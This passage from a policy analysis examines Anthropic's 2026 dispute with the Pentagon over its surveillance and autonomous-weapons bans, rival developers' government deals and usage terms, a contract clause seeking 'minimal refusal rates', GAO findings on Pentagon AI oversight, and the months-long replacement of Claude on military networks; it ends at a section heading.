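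The argument therefore applies much better to autonomous weapons than to mass surveillance. Anthropic worried partly that the weapons would be unreliable, and a worse model would make them less reliable. But it objected to mass surveillance regardless of how well the model worked. Greater accuracy would not remove that objection, because a more accurate model would identify the organisers of a protest more reliably.

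### OpenAI's reasons for signing

OpenAI began its public explanation of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon by saying that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. It said it had at first stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and that it was still unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security tasks.

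It also wanted to ease the dispute between the department and the AI companies. It asked officials to offer the same terms to every company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told them it opposed the supply-chain label. In return for taking part, it expected a seat on a Pentagon working group where the leading developers, cloud providers and officials would discuss privacy and new AI capabilities.

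That explanation doesn't cover what the Pentagon would have used if OpenAI had stayed away too. Altman addressed this in March, when he told staff that some rival would do whatever the government wanted. Together, the two statements make up most of the argument, which is that officials will get a strong model from somebody, so it is better that they get it from a company that keeps its filters on.

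OpenAI can't easily use this argument against Anthropic, though. OpenAI claims its agreement has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's did. If so, Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to a more careful supplier, and the work might have gone to a less careful one only if OpenAI had refused too.

In a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), Altman also said that the department itself wanted technical safeguards. If he was right, officials might have asked any supplier for them, and OpenAI's presence would then have mattered less than the company suggested.

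OpenAI gave a different reason in the national security principles it published in July. It wrote that the role of AI companies is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company also backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Its argument is about who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if every other supplier were as careful as OpenAI.

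### Whether the replacement gets weaker testing

A supplier that accepts looser terms may still test its model well. xAI's reported acceptance of "all lawful use" is evidence of what it will permit, but not of how often Grok makes mistakes.

The government can also test a model itself, whichever company supplies it. Thorough testing would catch many of the faults that a careless supplier missed. If the government tests poorly, it depends on the supplier's care, so losing a careful supplier harms it more.

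Some officials across the government told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had trouble getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' AI proposals, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* lists early testing and continuous evaluation among the six problem areas the auditors identified. An agency that can't find anyone to judge a proposal may not notice that its new model is worse than the old one.

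GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, covers only the Pentagon. It examines "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In 2021 the deputy defense secretary set out six tenets for this work, including oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

GAO surveyed an official in each of ten parts of the department, from the Army to the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project. The answers below come from *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ, and from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

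| Subject | What the ten officials answered | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the project's requirements were aligned with the tenets | Four said they were not | How the finished systems will perform |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it and three did not know | Whether it will happen, and who will act on the results |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some and four had not | Whether the four had looked |
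| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to | Whether these bodies have changed any project |

The four answers about requirements are hard to interpret. EconoTimes took them to mean that none of the requirements matched the tenets, but NPR's wording could also mean that they matched only in part. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and aren't binding rules, and that some projects were at an early stage. The six officials who identified risks may also have been the more careful ones, since a team has to look for risks to find them.

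Ten projects are too few to show how common such gaps are. Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, GAO called the survey nongeneralizable. Even if the ten had been a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey does show that the gaps exist, including in projects as serious as automatic target recognition.

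The survey also covered military AI in general. A target-recognition system may be an image classifier that has nothing in common with Claude or ChatGPT, so its faults would reveal little about theirs. The officials answered between June and August 2025, months before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached its peak, so their answers can't show whether testing got worse when the department began replacing Claude.

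The evidence on staffing is firmer, because it covers a whole office rather than a sample. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April. The council in which parts of the department share advice on Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and most of the survey took place during that gap.

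The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by October 22. In January, Hegseth had said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". In September, three Democratic senators wrote that they were increasingly concerned that the agencies were putting speed and "experimentation" ahead of governance.

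So it is plausible that the Pentagon would miss faults that a careless supplier had left in a model. But the division had seven empty posts while Claude was still running on the classified networks. Using a careful developer's model had not fixed the department's own oversight, and a contractor had no power to hire the missing staff.

The survey also contains some evidence against the idea that outside developers make AI safer. Bot Mutiny reports a complaint in an Air Force response that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. An in-house team with an open-weight model can at least inspect the weights and run any tests it likes, though it may lack the staff to do so.

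The military has its own reasons to want reliable systems. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI". This is convincing for weapons, because commanders don't want to hit the wrong target, but less so for surveillance, where wrongly flagging someone mostly harms that person and the agency may never learn of its mistake.

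### What a developer can see and control if it stays

A developer can't restrain a government's use of its model without knowing what the government is doing with it. If Anthropic had stayed on its old terms, it would have kept its contractual limits but still had no direct way to see whether officials on classified networks were obeying them.

OpenAI says that its filters and cleared staff let it "independently verify" compliance, but outsiders can't easily check this. The agency with the bulk data could divide a forbidden use into ordinary-looking pieces, which the filters may miss. Cleared employees who notice a forbidden use can't simply describe classified work to the public, whereas Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's request public.

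Some developers that stay have no contractual say in how their models are used. OpenAI's earlier agreement to offer ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon programme that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, was on "all lawful uses" terms. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, explained that this meant the company couldn't impose its own restrictions, for either moral or technical reasons. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made the same preference official. According to GAO, it specified that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

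Classified work may also be where the Pentagon's own checks are weakest. According to a Marine Corps response to the survey, Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. A developer with real access could do the most good in classified work, but outsiders would also find it hardest there to tell whether the developer had that access.

OpenAI's remedy for a breach is to end the contract, so its influence inside the Pentagon depends partly on the threat to leave. A developer that believes leaving always makes things worse can't make that threat credibly. If officials know that OpenAI will stay whatever they do, they have less reason to respect its limits.

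### Whether taking part lends approval

A developer's presence can also make a disputed use look respectable. OpenAI told the public that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use OpenAI's models for it. The Pentagon alone would have persuaded few critics, but the assurance may persuade more people when a company that publicly opposes such surveillance repeats it.

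If refusals make weapons work less respectable, as Glover argues, a company that agrees to do the work would make it more respectable. Nobody has measured this effect for AI companies, but the resignation at OpenAI and the surge in uninstalls suggest that many people lowered their opinion of the company instead of raising their opinion of the Pentagon.

### Evidence that could decide the matter

Anyone with access to both models could test part of the argument by having the same staff do the same government task with each and counting their errors. If the replacement did as well as the refused model, refusal would not have made the work less accurate. If it did much worse, the next question would be whether the Pentagon's own testers noticed and whether officials delayed the work because of it.

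Evidence about a developer's influence is harder to get, but OpenAI could publish some without revealing secrets. It could say how many requests its filters had blocked on classified systems and how often officials then dropped the work. One confirmed case of its filters or staff stopping a forbidden use would be a strong reason to stay, but if a forbidden use ran for months without OpenAI noticing, there would be strong reason to doubt that staying brings any control.

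GAO could also return to projects that changed suppliers and compare their testing and monitoring before and after the change. It would need to include projects that kept their supplier over the same period, because Hegseth's push for speed may have weakened the checks on those too.

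## Government versions of commercial models and the limits they keep

When a government changes suppliers, the new developer usually adapts its public chatbot before government staff use it. The developer removes some of its usual limits and keeps others, so knowing the supplier's name is little help in working out what officials can now do.

### From a commercial model to a government version

To make a government version, the developer or a cloud company first copies the model onto servers reserved for government data. Fortune (2026) described a small group of specialist companies that help agencies use commercial models without exposing secrets to unauthorized people. Nicolas Chaillan, whose platform Ask Sage serves thousands of Defense Department teams, estimated this market at about $2 billion.

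Security officials then have to approve the system. The Pentagon assigns cloud services an "Impact Level" based on how sensitive their data is. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three models had cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The level concerns data security, so a model could pass even if it refused many requests from soldiers.

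The developer can also change the filters. A filter built for the public may block any detailed question about nerve agents, including one an army doctor has good reason to ask. The developer can make the filter less sensitive, stop filtering that category or let the government choose the settings. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to remove many of its usual "user restrictions" for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, while keeping some guardrails, according to *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, a Reuters story published by iTnews. "User restrictions" could mean filters, contract terms or trained behaviour, and removing each would have a different effect.

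Added training changes the model itself. Anthropic says it used feedback from government customers to build Claude Gov, which it announced in June 2025. The company claims that Claude Gov better understands intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data.

The military also shares information with developers. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build military prototypes. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and describes it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The contracts allowed the companies to receive test datasets and briefings on missions and threats. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for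 intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Retraining can also change what a model refuses. A public model may decline to summarise a document marked secret because a member of the public probably shouldn't have it, but intelligence analysts read such documents as part of their job. Anthropic says that Claude Gov refuses less "when engaging with classified information", a narrower claim than refusing less in general. A model could summarise every secret report it receives and still decline to help plan an assassination.

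Finally, lawyers negotiate the usage terms. Anthropic says in its lawsuit that it loosened many of its standard restrictions when it developed Claude Gov, according to a Reuters summary by Sriram. But it kept the two bans that led the Pentagon to drop the company.

### Four government versions

| Version | Who may use it | Networks | What changed | Remaining limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | US national security agencies that work in classified settings | Classified | Anthropic says it refuses less with classified material and is better at intelligence and cybersecurity work | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
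| ChatGPT Mil | Pentagon staff and contractors on GenAI.mil | Unclassified, at Impact Level 5 | OpenAI agreed to remove many user restrictions but kept some guardrails | The GenAI.mil deal allows "all lawful uses"; OpenAI says its July principles apply too |
| Grok for Government | Pentagon staff and contractors on GenAI.mil | Impact Level 5; xAI has also agreed to classified use | Reuters reported a deal similar to OpenAI's | xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" |
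| Gemini for Government | Pentagon staff and contractors on GenAI.mil | Impact Level 5; a 2026 deal added classified networks | Reuters reported a deal similar to OpenAI's; for classified use, Google must help adjust filters on request | The classified deal names surveillance and autonomous weapons but gives Google no veto |

ChatGPT Mil is separate from OpenAI's service for classified networks, which has its own agreement. It went live on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The Pentagon intends it for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms. A ban on autonomous weapons makes little difference to this kind of work, but it could matter a great deal on classified networks, where the military plans missions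 and selects targets.

The limits in Google's classified Pentagon contract are weaker than they first appear. According to The Information's reporting, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The oversight condition could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case an agency could analyse millions of Americans' records as long as an official supervised the work. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, so the company has little power to stop either use. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* concluded that the deal lacked the restrictions that had got Anthropic blacklisted, although it does mention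 the same two uses.

Google can still decline to build something new. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. The refusal was effective because the Pentagon needed Google's engineers to do the work. Once officials have Gemini on a classified network, they can use it to plan a drone mission without asking Google for anything.

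### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one of the released contract documents called for models with "minimal refusal rates". The document is a version of P00003, an amendment that expanded OpenAI's July 2025 contract. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, the phrase appears in a description of work to test, evaluate and improve OpenAI's models for defence.

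The clause gives no number for "minimal", and the papers don't specify which kinds of request the model should rarely refuse, as Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* noted. This makes the clause hard to enforce. Suppose staff send a model 10,000 requests, 50 of which ask it to choose targets for a strike. If it refuses only those 50, its refusal rate is 0.5%, which sounds minimal even though the model has refused every request to choose a target.

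Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told reporters that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also describe a model that answers routine questions about weapons but still declines the most serious requests. The government blacked out much of the surrounding text, so readers can't tell which kind of model it wanted.

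OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the department proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says no active contract contains the phrase.

Some evidence casts doubt on this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. In a separate document signed on February 6, 2026, OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003. But if the draft and the final amendment had the same number, OpenAI could have signed a text without the clause. The complete signed amendment would show whether the clause was included.

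Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that refuses less. So officials wanted to change how the model behaved, not only to have permission in a contract. The papers don't show that OpenAI delivered such a model.

OpenAI said in February that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models. A model with very few trained refusals wouldn't necessarily contradict that statement, because OpenAI could train a model to answer nearly everything soldiers ask and still run a separate filter that blocks requests for surveillance. In a reply published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) drew a related distinction between "policy-level restrictions" on customers and "model-level safeguards".

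Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov doesn't include refusal rates, which would show how far the model had changed from the commercial version. A tester could measure them by giving both versions the same prompts and counting refusals separately for each kind of work, such as summarising secret documents, explaining weapons or selecting targets. Repeating the test with the filters off would show how much of the difference came from the weights. Only agencies that work in classified settings have access to Claude Gov, but the Pentagon could run these tests. Axios reported that Anthropic told a court the department can test models before deployment.

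### "All lawful purposes" and OpenAI's principles

OpenAI's contract for classified networks lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but the company also announced three "red lines" against using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 8, 2026) repeats the red lines and calls them consistent with a new set of national security principles. Those principles are worded differently from both the red lines and the contract.

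| Use | Contract wording that OpenAI published | July principles |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, and no retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No autonomous attacks without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by humans |
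| High-stakes decisions | The model may not take decisions for which law or policy requires human approval | No automated decisions with direct consequences for someone's rights, liberty or safety without human judgment |

For the agency with the bulk data, the contract is stricter than the principles. The contract's ban seems clearly to cover matching purchased phone locations to card payments to track Americans. Under the principles, officials could argue that an analysis was not "unauthorized" because a lawyer had approved it, and not "unconstrained" because it covered only three cities.

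The agency might not be able to use OpenAI's classified service at all. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use it. The current agreement presumably also excludes the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' location data.

But the exclusion doesn't cover every related part of the military. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that when OpenAI announced the exclusion, it already had a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to run both Cyber Command and the NSA. Training Cyber Command's staff doesn't break a promise about the NSA, but it does show that the limit depends on which office is the customer.

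The contract leaves the amount of human control over weapons to law and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says such a change wouldn't matter because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published excerpt cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with its date, January 25, 2023, but contains no sentence excluding later changes.

OpenAI's principles require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other conditions, but not to approve each action a system takes. A commander might satisfy them while using what many people would call an autonomous weapon, such as a drone sent to attack any radar in a particular valley for the next six hours and left to choose among the radars.

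OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, while such a weapon would need a model on board. This is an obstacle for a drone that has to work without a data link, but a model in a data centre could still draw up a list of targets before the drone takes off. The principles don't rule out targeting work, though they call for closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of it.

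OpenAI says the principles apply to its existing work with the Pentagon, which would include ChatGPT Mil. Yet the company had already accepted "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, and it can't add terms to a signed contract by publishing a statement. It could stop supplying the service if it disliked how officials used it, and the principles allow it to narrow, suspend or end a partnership.

Outsiders have had to judge the classified contract from excerpts. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only "snippets". The new surveillance wording was still unsigned when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it on March 3. In September, Evans said the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

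### How much the Pentagon escaped

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two bans, then signed with a company that announced the same two and a third. On paper, the Pentagon gained less freedom from the switch than the bitterness of the dispute would suggest.

The main change is who decides what the bans mean. Anthropic's two bans applied even when a use was legal. On weapons and high-stakes decisions, OpenAI's published contract mostly forbids what law or Pentagon policy already forbids, so officials who follow their own rules give up very little. The contract goes further on purchased data, which officials may not use to deliberately track Americans even when buying it is legal. Emil Michael had pushed Anthropic on this point, but he seems to have ended up with a ban from OpenAI.

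He doesn't have to use OpenAI's models for that work, though. When Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic's terms covered everything officials did there with a language model. Now an office with a disputed task can choose whichever supplier has the loosest terms. OpenAI's limits apply only to work done with its own models, so if Grok is good enough for the analysis, the office can do it under xAI's terms instead.

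### Who could detect a breach

Anthropic could not see how officials used Claude on classified networks. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

OpenAI should be able to see more, because it runs the filters and has its own people on site. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. Their stated job is to help officials install and use the system. They could notice a forbidden use, but they may be slow to report the officials they are there to help.

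The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. It might give OpenAI the right to inspect records of what users asked, or it might reserve that right for officials. The papers released from Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the absence isn't evidence of weaker oversight.

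OpenAI became more cautious in its claims about what it could see. In February it said its set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. In its July principles it accepted that in highly sensitive environments "our visibility may appropriately be limited". The principles cover OpenAI's government work in general, so that wording may not describe the Pentagon deployment, although classified military work is clearly a highly sensitive environment.

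Government inspectors are better placed to find a breach. In its principles, OpenAI proposes giving oversight officials technical help where the risk warrants it, including audit logs and software that detects misuse. It later argued that oversight institutions need to keep pace as AI speeds up national security work. A log might show that someone had matched ten million phone locations to card payments, but not whose records they were or why the agency wanted them. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US department, has the authority to ask for that information. However, inspectors general mainly look for waste, fraud and violations of the law, so one might leave a lawful analysis that broke OpenAI's terms to the company, even though the company wouldn't know about it.

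### Training on classified data

Government versions may soon differ much more from the commercial models they are based on. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the article, as quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, models such as Claude were already answering questions in classified settings, including to analyze targets in Iran.

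Those models could read a secret report without learning from it. A user gives the model the report and a question, and the model answers without any change to its weights. Training on the report would change the weights, so the model could later use the report's contents to answer a different user.

According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in an accredited data centre, using a copy of the model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the trained models performed.

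Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy at Google and OpenAI, worried more about leaks within the Pentagon than leaks to the public, according to Mondo's *Pentagon ide korak dalje*. If the whole department used one model, it might reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance. Ordinary software can check a user's clearance before opening a file, but nobody can reliably restrict access to a single report once a model has been trained on it. The Pentagon could train separate copies for groups with different clearances, but each copy would require more training and testing.

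This training could weaken refusals even if nobody intended it to. A model that learns from thousands of battlefield assessments may become more willing to discuss killing people, because the subject comes up routinely in its training examples. Few of the developer's safety researchers could check for this, since they would need clearance to examine the finished model.

Training a company's model on Pentagon data could also make it harder to switch suppliers the next time. The Pentagon would own the data and could use it to train another company's model, but it would have to repeat the training and testing before the replacement could match the old one. A developer whose model had been trained on years of intelligence reports would have more bargaining power if it later objected to a use. But if the Pentagon already had that model running on its own machines, as it did with Claude, the developer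 couldn't switch it off.

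## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in February 2026 but was still using it in September, which was possible because Anthropic had no way to switch it off. In that time, officials had to choose other models, get them running on classified networks and move staff onto them while fighting a war with Iran. They badly wanted the change and had plenty of money and several willing suppliers, so the case gives a fair idea of how fast a government can replace a model when most conditions are favourable.

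### From the demand to the ban

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and officials told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic later dated this demand to September 2025 in a court petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, making a general rule of what the Pentagon was already asking of Anthropic.

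Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It doubted Claude's reliability in weapons and believed that Claude, when used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Anthropic did offer some flexibility, but in a form that alarmed the Pentagon. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on December 4 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Elsewhere, he described this as Anthropic claiming an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would understandably not want to phone a supplier for permission in the middle of a mission.

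Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her account. She said Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors to choose from. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

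President Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation a little over an hour later. According to a source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth posted. The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. If that is right, the kind of work our agency with the bulk data wants to do was still in dispute at the end.

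### The dates of the removal

Hegseth announced the designation before Michael had finished the analysis meant to justify it. Michael dated his four-page risk memo March 2, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received two notices, under different procurement laws, on March 4. It challenged them in two courts on March 9, and the courts eventually reached opposite conclusions.

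The deadline for removing Claude also changed over time.

| Date in 2026 | Who set or reported the limit | When the Pentagon would stop using Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth, in social media posts | Within six months, so by August 27 |
| March 5 | The department's chief information officer, in a removal order | Within 180 days, so by September 1 |
| September 10 | Michael, speaking to reporters | By the end of the month, September 30 |
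| October 5 | A Pentagon official, answering the BBC | Use "has ceased" |

The late-August deadline in news reports and the 180 days in court references are almost the same limit, counted from different days. The March order is the better basis for judging whether the Pentagon finished on time, because it required each part of the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. The Pentagon finished about a month after that order's deadline.

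The lawsuits don't explain the overrun very well. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in the California case, temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, but she expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was handling the designation under the second law and refused on April 8 to suspend it. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the judges thought Anthropic risked a "relatively contained" financial loss. They gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon gets its AI "during an active military conflict".

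### Switching Claude off and replacing it

Civilian agencies cut off Claude much faster than the military did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on the day of the ban, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed all of the models by the end of the following week.

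Turning a model off takes much less work than replacing it, though. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The court papers record when agencies lost access but not how well their staff worked afterwards. Lin's injunction let civilian agencies bring Claude back after about a month, so their experience is a poor test of permanent replacement.

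The ban also disrupted contractors that had no say in the dispute. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defence start-ups, told CNBC that ten of its companies had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that the ban had thrown their members' workflows into disarray and would force companies to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

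The military took longer partly because Claude was built into other software, above all the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Replacing Claude meant getting another model to do each of these jobs inside Maven and checking that it did.

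### Forecasts and results

In February, insiders told Axios that rivals might need months to come close to Claude, and a senior official said replacing it would be massively disruptive. A few weeks after the ban, Michael said he expected minimal disruption.

Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI became the second company approved for classified settings in the week of the ban. This gave the government an advantage that insiders may not have expected. Yet the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

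On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was done. Vincent quoted him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Michael also said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both.

Michael was well placed to know, but he had a strong interest in saying so. He had led the failed talks and written the memo that called Anthropic a threat, and he was waiting for the D.C. Circuit's decision when he spoke. He offered no error rates or timings. It is also unclear what the 90% was a share of. If it was a share of systems, the remaining 10% could have included those that depended most on Claude.

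Even if users did prefer ChatGPT in September, they may have been comparing that summer's ChatGPT with the previous winter's Claude. Officials had little reason to test and install a newer version on Maven while they were trying to get rid of Claude, and OpenAI's models kept improving over the same months.

This hardly matters for the replacement argument, which holds as long as the substitute is good enough. But it means users' preferences don't show what the Pentagon lost by giving up Anthropic's newest models.

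Independent evidence suggests the department moved away from Claude more slowly than Michael described. In a BBC report relayed by MyJoyOnline, multiple people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude in the week before October 5. They said staff used it for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran, and considered it critical for sorting through vast quantities of information. A former senior defence official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools when Hegseth first gave the order.

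Other evidence in the same report supports Michael. Two people said some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, who may have known about only part of a very large department.

The two accounts conflict most directly over Maven. Several of the BBC's sources said analysts used Claude through Maven, but Michael said the Maven work had moved months earlier. The BBC didn't say when the Maven use ended, so its sources may have been describing the spring. Claude could also have remained in use elsewhere, in the tenth of the work that Michael said was unfinished.

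The Pentagon's move away from Claude seems to be complete. A Pentagon spokesperson repeated to a second outlet, MeriTalk, that use had ceased (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Both confirmations come from the Pentagon, but a false one would be hard to sustain because so many staff and contractors would know.

Michael was right that the Pentagon could leave Claude. Neither he nor the BBC's sources described any operation that the Pentagon cancelled or postponed because it lacked a model. But the move took seven months and overran its deadline, so it was harder than "minimal disruption" suggests. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who had warned about slow installations, told the BBC that the delay showed these models "are not just plug and play".

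The insiders were about right that replacing Claude would take months. But at least some of that time went to testing and installing the new models, which would have been necessary even if ChatGPT had been as good as Claude in February.

The Pentagon also avoided the hardest part of a switch by keeping the old model until replacements were ready. Hegseth's February order required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. When the war with Iran began the next day, analysts did not have to work without a language model or trust one they had barely tested. The Pentagon could tolerate the delay largely because Anthropic was still supplying Claude for the uses it had not refused.

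### Why the government still wanted Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get Anthropic's newest model. On April 7, the company announced that it would release the model, Mythos, to selected users for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

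The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so if those reports are right, part of the department began using a new Anthropic model within weeks of the ban. A BBC source also said that Pentagon employees used Claude tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". That can't be quite right for Mythos unless some staff had it before April, but it fits the reports about the NSA.

Officials' choices of model are better evidence than any interview of how replaceable they thought Anthropic was. They were willing to move to ChatGPT and Grok for sorting intelligence, but at least some of them wanted Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, even though asking for it was politically damaging.

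### The ruling for Anthropic in California

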